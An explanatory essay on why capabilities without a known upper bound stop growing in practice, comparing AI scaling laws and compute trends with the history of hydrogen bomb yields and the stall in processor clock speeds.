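# Practical limits on capabilities that have no known upper bound, from hydrogen bombs to AI scaling

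## What it means for a capability to have no known limit

A technical capability has no known limit when nobody has found a principle of physics or mathematics that would stop its growth at a particular level. Its growth often stops, slows or changes direction anyway, for reasons such as cost, supply, law or lack of use. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that once designers could ignite a hydrogen bomb, there would be "no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the one imposed by the need to deliver it.

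The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Systems have kept improving as developers used more computation, and nobody knows the level at which that improvement has to end. A *bound in principle* is a maximum that follows from physics, mathematics or the definition of the measure. A *practical ceiling* is the level at which growth stops or stalls because of delivery, cost, supply, law or lack of use, even though more growth is possible in principle.

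### Three claims about bounds

"There is no limit" can mean quite different things, and people slide from one meaning to another without noticing.

Sometimes people know the bound and are nowhere near it. Nothing can travel faster than light, which covers about 1.08 billion kilometres per hour. The fastest human-made object, NASA's Parker Solar Probe, reached 692,000 kilometres per hour as it passed the Sun in December 2024, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Parker Solar Probe Makes History With Closest Pass to the Sun* (2024). Light is about 1,560 times as fast. NASA (2025) reported that the probe equalled its record on three later passes, and the agency expects it to stay in the same orbit. The orbit sets the probe's top speed, so a forecaster could not have predicted where the record would settle from the speed of light alone.

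In other cases nobody knows of a bound. For example, no one has derived a maximum for how capable an AI system can become, or proved that there isn't one. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that researchers cannot reliably predict where diminishing returns (each further unit of input adding less output than the one before) will hold progress back. The claim that a capability has no known limit describes current knowledge, so a new result could overturn it.

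The claim that no bound exists is much stronger and requires a proof. Euclid proved it for prime numbers, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, by showing that for any prime there is a larger one. Even with such a proof, the largest known example can go unbeaten for years. GIMPS (2024), a volunteer project that searches for very large primes, announced a prime with 41,024,320 digits almost six years after the previous record. Its finder, Luke Durant, had run thousands of graphics processors in 17 countries for nearly a year, at a cost of $2 million according to Popular Science's *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*.

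Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes doesn't show that there are infinitely many Mersenne primes, though the two claims are easily confused. Mersenne primes are one less than a power of two, and GIMPS looks only for them because computers can test them faster. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, and GIMPS claims only that larger ones "almost certainly" exist.

### The minimum rule and the marginal rule

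Growth can hit a practical ceiling when it needs several inputs at once and one runs short. Suppose a workshop has 70 bicycle frames and 100 wheels. It can build 50 bicycles. More frames would not raise that number, but 20 more wheels would raise it to 60. Under the *minimum rule*, the input that is scarcest relative to what each unit of output needs sets the level of output. Wheels are the workshop's *binding constraint*, the one that limits growth now, so relaxing any other changes nothing. The binding constraint can change. Once the workshop has 140 wheels, it can use all 70 frames, and any further growth requires more frames as well as more wheels.

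Under the *marginal rule*, growth stops where one more unit costs more than it is worth, even if nothing is in short supply. Say a farmer can buy fertiliser at $30 a bag. The first bag adds $100 worth of grain, the second $60, the third $35 and the fourth $20. The farmer buys three bags and stops, although a fourth would still have raised the harvest. If the price falls to $15, the farmer buys the fourth as well. This kind of limit moves when prices change or when someone changes their mind about what the output is worth. Durant spent $2 million on a prime that qualified for an award of $3,000. He wanted to show that graphics processors were good for something besides AI, and that was evidently worth the money to him.

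A real ceiling can involve both, since a scarce input usually gets expensive before it runs out. The two still require different evidence. To apply the minimum rule, a forecaster has to know how much of each input exists and how much each unit of output uses. The marginal rule requires an estimate of value, which is generally harder to get. The research organisation Epoch AI applied marginal reasoning to the length of AI training runs. Chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow every year, so a developer that keeps one run going gives up the chance to start a better one later. Past some length, extending the run is no longer worthwhile, even though the developer still could.

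### A ceiling belongs to a measure

Bengio and colleagues give the example of passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots for practical reasons. The number of passengers kept growing after 1960, so whether aviation hit a ceiling depends on whether it is measured by speed or by passengers.

Measures of AI can also move in opposite directions. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than the earlier GPT-4.5, but it did better on a range of tests. Some measures also have a limit by definition. A test score can't exceed 100%, so once systems get close to that, the score has little room to rise even if the ability it is meant to track keeps improving.

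### Training compute and scaling laws

Most forecasts of AI progress start from *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For an ordinary language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the training compute of the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

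A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. The usual measure of error is the *loss*, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the standard form as

L = E + K × C^(−κ)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and K and κ are constants that researchers fit to data. E is a floor. Text is never fully predictable, so some loss remains however good the model is; *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor with the loss of the best possible predictor. Loss thus has a bound in principle, even though nobody knows of one for capability.

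The part of the loss above the floor is the *excess loss*, and the exponent κ determines how fast it falls as compute increases. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that halving the excess loss takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute. If κ is 0.1, that is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much. The table uses the same exponent and lowers the excess loss in equal steps from an invented starting value of 1.0.

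| Excess loss falls | Compute for this step grows by a factor of | Total compute, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| from 1.0 to 0.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| from 0.9 to 0.8 | 3.2 | 9.3 |
| from 0.8 to 0.7 | 3.8 | 35 |
| from 0.7 to 0.6 | 4.7 | 165 |
| from 0.6 to 0.5 | 6.2 | 1,024 |

The table shows no point at which more compute stops reducing loss. A tenfold increase in compute always removes about 21% of the remaining excess loss, which makes excess loss a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. But each further reduction of the same size requires multiplying compute by a larger factor than the last. Under the marginal rule, growth could end at any row, depending on how much a tenth of a point of loss is worth to whoever pays for the compute.

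How bad this is in practice depends on the exponent, which researchers disagree about. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) puts typical values at 0.05 to 0.10 and calls the resulting demand for resources unsustainable, while accepting that models have kept improving with size. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports steeper exponents of around 1/3 in the later part of training. These exponents don't all describe the same quantity. If model size and data each have an exponent of 1/3, Lu's formula for combining them gives a compute exponent of 1/6. Halving the excess loss then still takes 64 times the compute, compared with 1,024 times at a compute exponent of 0.10.

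Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the floor, the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits one set of training runs both ways and reports a compute exponent of 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one. Without a floor, halving the loss takes about 7 million times the compute. With one, halving the loss above the floor takes about 43,000 times. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor changed the exponent for model size by nearly a factor of two. A floor is not obviously good news, because the faster decline applies only to the loss above it. Succi and colleagues argue along these lines that their conclusion still holds with a floor.

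The fits also describe only the range of scales they were fitted to. The *Logarithmic-time Schedules* data followed one exponent at small scale (about 0.115) and a much smaller one at large scale (about 0.032). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, cautions against taking a scaling law as a universal theorem rather than a local empirical model. A straight line over many factors of ten is decent evidence about the next factor of ten, but weak evidence about the fifth one after that line ends.

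The minimum rule also appears within these laws. A more detailed version has separate terms for model size and data. Suppose the loss is 0.45 above the floor, with 0.40 coming from too small a model and 0.05 from too little data. Unlimited data would reduce the total only to 0.40, whereas a model large enough to halve the model-size term would reduce it to 0.25. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* uses the strict form of the minimum rule, in which the larger term alone determines the loss above the floor. In either version, developers do best to increase model size and data together.

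### Effective compute

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. To measure this progress on the same scale as hardware progress, researchers use *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs only a third of the compute for the same result, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁵. Bengio and colleagues cite an efficiency gain of two to six times a year. With training compute also growing fivefold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10 to 30 each year.

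This is one answer to the charge of unsustainability. In Lu's view, hardware and software efficiency have to keep doubling to offset the rising burden of diminishing returns. With Lu's illustrative exponent of 0.063, halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute, or about seven years of fivefold annual growth. If the physical budget stays constant and efficiency doubles every 16 months, Lu's formula gives about 20 years.

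The efficiency gain is much harder to measure than the compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess, which includes training after the initial stage, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The gain may also vary with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a lenient loss target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one, which took more compute. If that pattern holds for large models, part of what looks like progress in algorithms depends on growth in compute and would fade if compute stopped growing. The largest model in the experiments had only about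 29 million parameters, so applying the result to the largest systems is a long extrapolation.

### Lower error, capability and value

Loss is an average over a huge number of small predictions, and hardly anyone wants low loss for its own sake. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and errors are independent across steps, a system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. Cutting the error per step by nine percentage points takes the system from nearly useless to fairly dependable. Zhao and Ren describe how this kind of scoring can make a smooth improvement look like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

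A scaling law gives the change in loss for a change in compute but, as Lu points out, does not guarantee any particular level of capability at a given amount of compute. Forecasters have to supply the link between compute and capability themselves. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), for instance, assumes that effective compute determines an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the system completes at a stated success rate. The paper requires the relation between effective compute and time horizon to be smooth but does not otherwise specify its form.

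A high test score does not show that a model is valuable in practice. Bengio and colleagues note that a score of 90% on a programming test does not mean that a model can build working software. They also cite a study in which AI assistance slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, though the programmers believed they were working faster. The tools in that study are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better. But the programmers' mistake still matters for the marginal rule, because they were best placed to judge what the assistance was worth.

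## The hydrogen bomb: why explosive yield stopped growing

In 1949, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, the General Advisory Committee wrote that only the need to deliver it would limit its power. The atomic bombs of the time drew their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. The Nagasaki bomb had a *yield* (the energy an explosion releases, in tons of TNT) of about 20,000 tons, or 20 kilotons. In 1961, the Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen bomb of 50 megatons (Mt), or 50 million tons, about 2,500 times the Nagasaki yield. No country has exploded a larger bomb, although American and Soviet designers had plans for much larger ones.

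### What the committee claimed in 1949

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to start fusion, the joining of light atoms, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee reasoned that the yield would be proportional to the amount of deuterium, and that deuterium was cheap. This depended on getting the fuel to ignite. The committee put the chance of a working weapon within five years at better than even, and the first test came three years later.

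The committee qualified the claim, writing that the usual estimate, given the aircraft likely to be available, was a bomb some hundreds of times as powerful as existing fission bombs. If those had yields of about 20 kilotons, that means very roughly 4 to 18 Mt. The largest bomb the United States ever deployed had a yield of about 25 Mt, so the estimate was a decent forecast of the practical limit, made before anyone had shown that the weapon would work.

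The committee's economic forecast was less accurate. It could not tell whether a hydrogen bomb would destroy more or less area per dollar than a fission bomb, but it saw no chance that *small* hydrogen bombs would be economical. Small hydrogen bombs now make up most of the American arsenal. The warheads on US Trident and Minuteman III missiles have yields of 100 to 455 kilotons, according to *Getting from megatons to kilotons*, an article on the Australian defence-policy site The Strategist.

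The committee also pointed out that the size limits would not apply to a bomb carried by ship or submarine. In *Memorandum from Kaysen to President Kennedy*, the White House aide Carl Kaysen (1963) described American planners' early concepts for using ships to carry very large bombs to harbours, or into deep water to raise tidal waves or spread fallout. Planners later turned to aircraft and missiles. If payload had been the only limit on yields, they could easily have avoided it by using ships.

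### How far yields rose

The historian Alex Wellerstein traces the idea of a 100 Mt bomb to calculations at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in October 1944 in *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). The first test of a full hydrogen device, in November 1952, yielded 10 Mt. A more compact version yielded 15 Mt in March 1954, far more than its designers expected, and the fallout forced the evacuation of atolls downwind.

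Four months later Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb, told the General Advisory Committee about two further designs at his laboratory in Livermore. Gnomon would yield 1,000 Mt and set off Sundial, which would yield 10,000 Mt. After Teller left, the members recorded that they were shocked, and one said that such a weapon would contaminate the Earth. The physicist Isidor Rabi suspected an "advertising stunt". He was wrong, at least about Gnomon, because Livermore worked on it for several more years and planned to test a prototype in 1956, though the test never took place. A 1963 study estimated that a 10,000 Mt explosion 45 kilometres up could start fires across an area 800 kilometres in diameter, about the size of France.

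The US Air Force wanted larger bombs too, though not on Teller's scale. In 1957 the commander of its nuclear bomber force made a 60 Mt bomb his top priority. A year later the Air Force asked for a study of weapons between 100 and 1,000 Mt. Its staff concluded that a 1,000 Mt weapon might be feasible but was not desirable, since lethal radioactivity might drift beyond the enemy's borders and even a test might be impractical. The largest bomb the United States deployed was the Mark 41, at about 25 Mt. More than 500 were in service between 1960 and 1976, according to *Megatonnage of U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, a chart by the arms-control organisation NTI.

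Soviet designers had a bomb of 20 to 30 Mt ready in 1956. Officials postponed the test because nobody could predict the blast and fallout well enough, and the government later had the bomb dismantled. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to resume testing after a voluntary moratorium of almost three years. The physicist Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues then designed and built a 100 Mt bomb in about four months. Sakharov worried about deaths from fallout, so he had the test version altered to release half the energy. It exploded over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya on 30 October 1961, with a yield of 50 Mt, and later became known as Tsar Bomba, "emperor bomb".

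### Blast grows more slowly than yield

The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume of air, and the volume of a sphere grows as the cube of its radius. To produce the same pressure at twice the distance, a bomb needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times the yield. The radius r within which blast does a given level of damage therefore grows as the cube root of the yield Y, and the damaged area A grows as the two-thirds power:

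r ∝ Y^(1/3)  and  A ∝ Y^(2/3)

Raising the yield from 10 to 100 Mt multiplies the damage radius by 2.15 and the damaged area by 4.64. Wellerstein gives the radius of medium damage as 15 kilometres for 10 Mt and 33 kilometres for 100 Mt. But weight grows roughly in proportion to yield, so one 100 Mt bomb weighs about as much as ten 10 Mt bombs. If their circles of damage don't overlap, the ten smaller bombs damage 10 ÷ 4.64 = 2.15 times the area of the large one. More generally, dividing a fixed total yield among n bombs multiplies the damaged area by the cube root of n.

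The majority of the General Advisory Committee seems to have used the same rule in 1949. It expected a hydrogen bomb to release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area, close to the 22 to 100 times that the two-thirds power gives.

Popular accounts have often understated how much more damage a large bomb does than a smaller one. Wellerstein calls a 100 Mt explosion "only a little more than twice as damaging" as one of 10 Mt, which is true of the radius of destruction but not of the area. When a reader raised this in the comments on his companion post, *The possibility of bigger bangs*, Wellerstein (2021) replied that distance matters more for targeting, because it determines how far a bomb can miss and still destroy its target. That is a fair defence for a single bunker, but area is the more natural measure for a city. Time's 1963 cover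 story *Defense* went further and claimed that two well-placed 10 Mt warheads could do almost as much damage as one of 100 Mt. By area, two of them do 43% as much damage, and it takes between four and five to match the larger bomb.

Heat follows a different rule from blast because it spreads over the surface of a sphere, which grows only as the square of the radius. In perfectly clear air, the area exposed to a given amount of heat would grow in direct proportion to yield, so ten 10 Mt bombs would set fire to no more land than one 100 Mt bomb. Real air absorbs some of the heat, which puts the single large bomb at a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it has with blast. At yields of thousands of megatons, the ordinary blast rules no longer apply because the explosion in effect blows a hole in the atmosphere, so the damage on the ground may well have an upper limit even if yield has none.

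### Which yield destroys most per dollar

The committee's criterion, damage area per dollar, has an exact answer under simple assumptions. The model that follows comes from none of the historical documents, and its prices are invented. Suppose it costs a fixed sum F to deliver a bomb, whatever its size, and each megaton of yield costs a further c. One bomb then costs F + cY and damages an area kY^(2/3), where k is a constant. The area per dollar is

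kY^(2/3) ÷ (F + cY)

Raising the yield by 1% raises the area by about two-thirds of 1%. It raises the cost by a smaller percentage as long as delivery makes up most of the bill, and by a larger one once the explosive dominates. The best yield is the one at which the two percentages are equal, which happens when explosive makes up two-thirds of the total cost:

cY ÷ (F + cY) = 2/3,  and so  Y = 2F/c

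The table sets c at $1 million per megaton and counts the area that a 1 Mt bomb damages as one unit.

| Yield of each bomb | Area per $100 million if delivery costs $5 million | If delivery costs $10 million | If delivery costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mt | 16.7 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 Mt | 29.2 | 19.5 | 5.3 |
| 10 Mt | 30.9 (best) | 23.2 | 7.7 |
| 20 Mt | 29.5 | 24.6 (best) | 10.5 |
| 50 Mt | 24.7 | 22.6 | 13.6 |
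| 100 Mt | 20.5 | 19.6 | 14.4 (best) |

Cheaper delivery therefore favours smaller bombs. When reaching an enemy is expensive, a country has reason to put a lot of yield on each bomber or missile, but once it has plenty of missiles it does better to spread the yield among them. Consistent with this, Time's *The Atom* reported that many American military analysts in 1961 took the 50 Mt test as a sign of weakness, because it could mean that the Soviet Union had too few missiles to deliver large numbers of smaller warheads.

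The model does not give a sharp ceiling, though. With delivery at $10 million, a 100 Mt bomb damages only about 20% less area per dollar than a bomb of the best size. The best size also depends heavily on c, and if fuel is as cheap as the committee believed, c is small and the best bomb is very large. In 1952 RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, expected hydrogen bombs of 1 to 25 Mt to cost only about twice as much in scarce materials as a standard atomic bomb. At those prices, cost alone would hardly have kept yields from growing past 25 Mt.

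Weight probably mattered more than the price of fuel. The same formula works in kilograms if F is the weight every warhead needs regardless of yield and c is the additional weight per megaton. A missile with a limited payload therefore does best with moderate-sized warheads, however cheap the fuel. This assumes that blast does the damage. If the damaged area grows as some other power b of the yield, the best yield is bF ÷ ((1 − b)c), which increases without limit as b approaches 1. For fire in clear air, the model gives no best yield, and a planner would load the biggest bomb the aircraft could carry.

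### What aircraft and missiles could carry

A bomb's yield per kilogram has an upper bound, even though its total yield may have none in principle. Theodore Taylor, a weapon designer quoted in Wellerstein's *Kilotons per kilogram* (2013), put the theoretical maximum at 17 kilotons per kilogram for fission and 50 for fusion. American weapons had reached about 6, which Taylor thought was probably close to the practical limit. A 10-tonne bomb could therefore yield at most 500 Mt, and would yield about 60 Mt at the ratio designers achieved.

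Aircraft limited the yield of a bomb, but that limit was higher than the yields of the bombs in service. A B-52 bomber could carry two Mark 41s, for a total of about 50 Mt. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons laboratories, estimated that a scaled-up Mark 41 would weigh about 16 tonnes, yield 50 to 65 Mt and just fit into the B-52's bomb bay. The Soviet bomb weighed 27 tonnes and did not fit into its aircraft, so the crew flew with it hanging partly outside.

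Planners also worried about whether the crew could escape. RAND calculated that the heat from a 25 Mt bomb might leave a B-47 or an early B-52 only a marginal chance of getting away. But another 50 or 60 seconds of falling time would solve the problem, and a parachute could provide that, as one did in the Soviet test. Bomber size and crew escape therefore don't explain well why American yields stopped at 25 Mt.

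For missiles, payload was closer to being the binding constraint, and it mattered more as missiles replaced bombers. Kaysen told President John F. Kennedy that available payloads were the controlling factor and that there was no need to develop very large missile warheads unless the government planned a larger rocket. Military planners had put delivery first from early on. A 1952 Atomic Energy Commission paper records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted weapons of one megaton or more, provided they fitted the delivery systems of 1954.

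Large rockets also had a strategic drawback. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told senators in August 1963 that the huge missiles needed for very high yields would be harder and more costly to protect, hide or move. They would suit a country that meant to strike first better than one that had to survive an attack and strike back. Several smaller warheads could also overwhelm defences that might stop a single large one. Neither argument depends on the two-thirds power, so both apply even to fire damage, where the case for dividing the yield is weakest.

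### Better aim and multiple warheads

High yield can make up for poor aim. In its 1952 study, RAND calculated the odds of destroying a physically tough target such as a steel plant. When half of all bombs landed within 8,000 feet (2.4 kilometres) of the aiming point, a 150-kiloton bomb had a 5% chance of destroying the plant, a 5 Mt bomb 50% and a 25 Mt bomb 80%. When half landed within 3,000 feet, the smallest bomb's chance rose to 30% and both larger bombs were practically certain to destroy the plant, so going from 5 to 25 Mt added practically nothing.

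Under the cube rule, a bomb that lands half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield. The cube rule also supports the Pentagon's rule of thumb, which Time reported in 1963, that improving accuracy by 20% was worth as much as doubling the yield, because cutting the miss distance by a fifth reduces the required yield by 49%. *Getting from megatons to kilotons* puts the typical miss of the early Atlas missile at 1.8 kilometres and that of today's Minuteman III at 120 metres. That 15-fold improvement cuts the yield needed to cover the typical miss by a factor of about 3,400.

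A missile that can send several warheads to separate targets benefits from the two-thirds power just as a bomber with ten bombs does. It also lowers the delivery cost of each warhead, which further reduces the best yield.

Better accuracy and multiple warheads, however, came too late to explain the original ceiling. American yields had reached their maximum by about 1960, when missiles still carried one warhead each and missed by a kilometre or more. According to Wellerstein, every American warhead under a tonne that yields between 100 kilotons and a megaton dates from after 1962. The two developments explain why yields fell later and why nobody had much reason to raise them again, but not why the 60 Mt bomb of 1957 never entered service.

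### Whether anything was worth the yield

A 10 Mt bomb with a damage radius of 15 kilometres covers about 700 square kilometres, enough to cover most cities. A 100 Mt bomb covers about 3,400, but much of the additional area would be suburbs, farmland or sea. Wellerstein quotes a scientist at the Sandia weapons laboratory who drily told colleagues early in 1962 that the Soviet test had led some Americans to suspect they had overlooked a good use for such bombs. He added that military officers wanted a few developed and would be glad to stockpile some, although he knew of no targets that justified them.

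Kennedy's government said the same in public. In *White House Statement Concerning Soviet Plans To Test a 50-Megaton Bomb*, Kennedy (1961) said that the United States had known since 1957 how to make bombs of 50 to 100 Mt and higher, but that they were "not essential to our military needs". The statement was meant to play down a Soviet propaganda success, so it is weak evidence of what officials believed, and several of them privately disagreed with it.

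In March 1963 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs set a formal requirement for a bomb with the highest yield that a B-52 could carry and that the laboratories could achieve without further nuclear tests. According to Kaysen, the Joint Chiefs argued that Soviet targets were becoming more numerous and better protected, that a large bomb could destroy targets whose location was uncertain, and that it would bring psychological and political advantages. Wellerstein found in records from 1964 that the Department of Defense also considered such weapons "significantly superior" against very hard targets such as deep bunkers.

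The case for many small bombs is weaker against deep bunkers. Dividing the yield increases the area under moderate pressure, but a deep bunker fails only under an extreme shock at one place. Twenty explosions that each fall short of that shock may leave it intact. So the Sandia scientist's claim that no known target justified very large bombs was too strong. Deep bunkers were a real but narrow use for them, and hardly called for large numbers.

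Senior officials also pressed for bigger bombs, so not everyone thought they were pointless. The Air Force's chief of staff testified in August 1963 that he still wanted a bomb above 50 Mt and that his service had asked for one as early as 1954, according to the newspaper report *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* (Papers Past). In *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to Secretary of Defense*, John McCone warned that a test ban would preserve a Soviet lead in weapons between 13 and 100 Mt.

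### Fear of publicity

Political concerns had already counted against large bombs in the 1950s. In 1957 Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked President Dwight Eisenhower whether the proposed 60 Mt bomb was consistent with moral law. Eisenhower ordered a study, which concluded that developing the bomb was probably not appropriate, mainly because of the bad publicity expected at home and abroad. The study found no moral difference between large weapons and any other weapon of mass destruction.

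The Air Force kept asking for the bomb and expected a test in 1958, but Eisenhower limited that year's whole test series to 15 Mt, which ruled out the test. This is the clearest case in the American record of a political decision stopping a particular increase in yield. The Livermore laboratory said it could supply a 60 Mt bomb weighing about 11 tonnes even without a test, so neither physics nor aircraft size prevented the increase.

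The same concern returned under Kennedy, who had publicly condemned the Soviet bomb. William Foster, the government's chief arms-control official, warned in May 1963 that news of American studies would damage the US position in negotiations with the Soviet Union. Kaysen expected a development programme of that size to become public anyway. At some point the government barred the Atomic Energy Commission from developing weapons whose casings would not fit into existing aircraft, probably because people would notice them.

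### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space (National Security Archive, 2003) but left underground tests legal. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 (Federation of American Scientists, *Senate Approves Test Ban*, 1963).

The treaty set no limit on yield, but it limited the yield of tests in practice because it allowed them only underground. The ground has to contain the whole fireball of an underground explosion. A 50 Mt fireball has a radius of about 3 miles (5 kilometres), and the deepest mine in the world goes down only 2.5 miles (4 kilometres). The Atomic Energy Commission advised the White House and Congress that very high yields were the one area in which it could learn little from underground tests. According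 to Wellerstein, the United States had to choose between superbombs and the treaty.

However, a country can build a bomb it has not tested. McNamara told the Senate that the laboratories could develop a 50 to 60 Mt warhead for the B-52 without any tests, and a 35 Mt warhead for the Titan II missile with underground tests. The treaty therefore still allowed a bomb with roughly twice the yield of the largest American one.

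The test ban did prevent further improvement. Kaysen had reported that new concepts and atmospheric tests might double the yield of the proposed bomb for perhaps $20 million to $30 million more and a delay of a year or two. After the American tests of 1962, designers thought they might fit 50 Mt into about 4.5 tonnes, or 11 kilotons per kilogram, nearly twice the best yield-to-weight ratio that American weapons had achieved. A bomb that light would have considerably weakened the argument that high-yield bombs were too heavy. Nobody ever tested one at that yield, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

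In March 1964 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1964) dropped their demand to start work on the B-52 bomb immediately. They wrote that without atmospheric tests, developing it would hardly improve the ratio of yield to weight, and that the effort would be better spent on research into more advanced designs. They still wanted research on very high yields to continue as far as the treaty allowed, and pointed out that future rockets might be able to carry such warheads.

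About a year after Kennedy ordered a review of the question, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy gave President Lyndon Johnson the final advice in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Bundy reported that the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission both recommended against the bomb, because a B-52 could already carry two bombs from the existing stockpile and the new option was not worth the expense. Government censors have blacked out the yields and the estimated difference in effectiveness. Under the cube-root rule, two 25 Mt bombs would cover 26% more area than one 50 Mt bomb. This is an example of the marginal rule, since the government could have had more yield but decided against paying for it.

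The order of events makes it hard to name one cause. Politics had stopped the 60 Mt bomb in 1958, five years before the treaty. The treaty then ruled out the designs most likely to make very high yields attractive, leaving a heavy bomb that could do little more than two existing ones. Without the treaty, the 1964 calculation might have had a different result, because the Pentagon had wanted the bomb only a year earlier and improving it would have cost little by military standards.

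American officials kept the option open by planning to be ready to test a device of 50 to 100 Mt within 90 days if the Soviet Union broke the treaty, and Sandia built enormous casings to practise with. But Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded in his journal that around February 1964 an official who was rewriting the request for casing tests found the arguments for an offensive weapon unpersuasive. Wellerstein, who quotes the entry, dates the end of the idea to the late 1970s, when Sandia gave NASA some of the equipment it had made for moving the casings.

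### A ceiling on the bomb but not on the arsenal

The largest American bomb stayed at 25 Mt, but the total yield of the American stockpile reached about 20,000 Mt in 1960, twenty times that of the 1,000 Mt bomb the government had thought undesirable. Wellerstein therefore argues that neither superpower gave up giant bombs out of shock at the amount of destruction. Giant bombs were harder to use, and they made the arms race look ridiculous in a way that thousands of smaller ones did not.

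The Department of Energy (1993) reported that total American megatonnage peaked around 1960 and had since fallen to about 10% of the peak. The number of warheads kept rising until 1967, when it reached 31,255, according to the U.S. government (2010). Anyone who tracked the arms race by the power of the largest bomb would have seen it level off around 1960, years before the number of warheads peaked.

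## Processor clock speed: one measure stalled while computing power kept growing

A processor works in step with a clock, an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate. At each tick, the processor's circuits finish one small piece of work and pass on the result. *Clock speed* is the number of ticks per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at less than a thousandth of a gigahertz. By early 2002, the company was selling a 2.2 GHz chip and forecasting 20 GHz for about 2007. Its chips reached 3.8 GHz before progress stalled. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts.

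As with the hydrogen bomb, one measure stopped growing while another continued. Clock speed stalled, but chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors, the microscopic switches that make up a chip, and used them to do more work with each tick of the clock.

### Where the speed came from

A *gate* is a small group of transistors that performs one logical operation, such as giving a 1 only if both inputs are 1. Each tick has to last long enough for a signal to pass through a chain of gates. Designers can therefore raise the clock speed by making gates faster or chains shorter, and in the 1990s they did both. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), a conference paper by an Intel executive, reports a 50-fold increase in clock speed over ten years and attributes a factor of about 13 to better manufacturing and about 4 to better design.

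Designers shortened the chains of gates by dividing the work on each instruction into more and smaller steps, as on an assembly line. By 2001 the chains were approaching 12 standard gate delays, which Kahng's *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* describes as a basic limit for doing useful work within one clock tick. From then on, higher clock speeds had to come from faster gates.

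### Dennard's scaling rule

Smaller transistors make faster gates. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out how to shrink a transistor without otherwise changing how it behaves. They divided the voltages and all the dimensions, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by a factor κ, and multiplied the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by κ. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and electrons move at the same speed over a shorter distance.

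The effect on heat follows from the formula for the power that a gate uses when it switches:

P = C × V² × f

Here C is the capacitance (the charge needed to raise the voltage of the gate's output and wires by one volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of switches per second. A typical new generation of chips had a κ of about 1.4.

| Quantity | Multiplied by | If κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
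| Capacitance C | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage V | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Frequency f | κ | 1.4 |
| Power per gate, C × V² × f | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Area per gate | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Chipmakers could thus fit twice as many gates on a chip and run them 40% faster without producing more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with a κ of 5 by building transistors with insulating layers of both thicknesses. The measured curves for the two sizes looked much the same once the team rescaled voltage and current by a factor of five.

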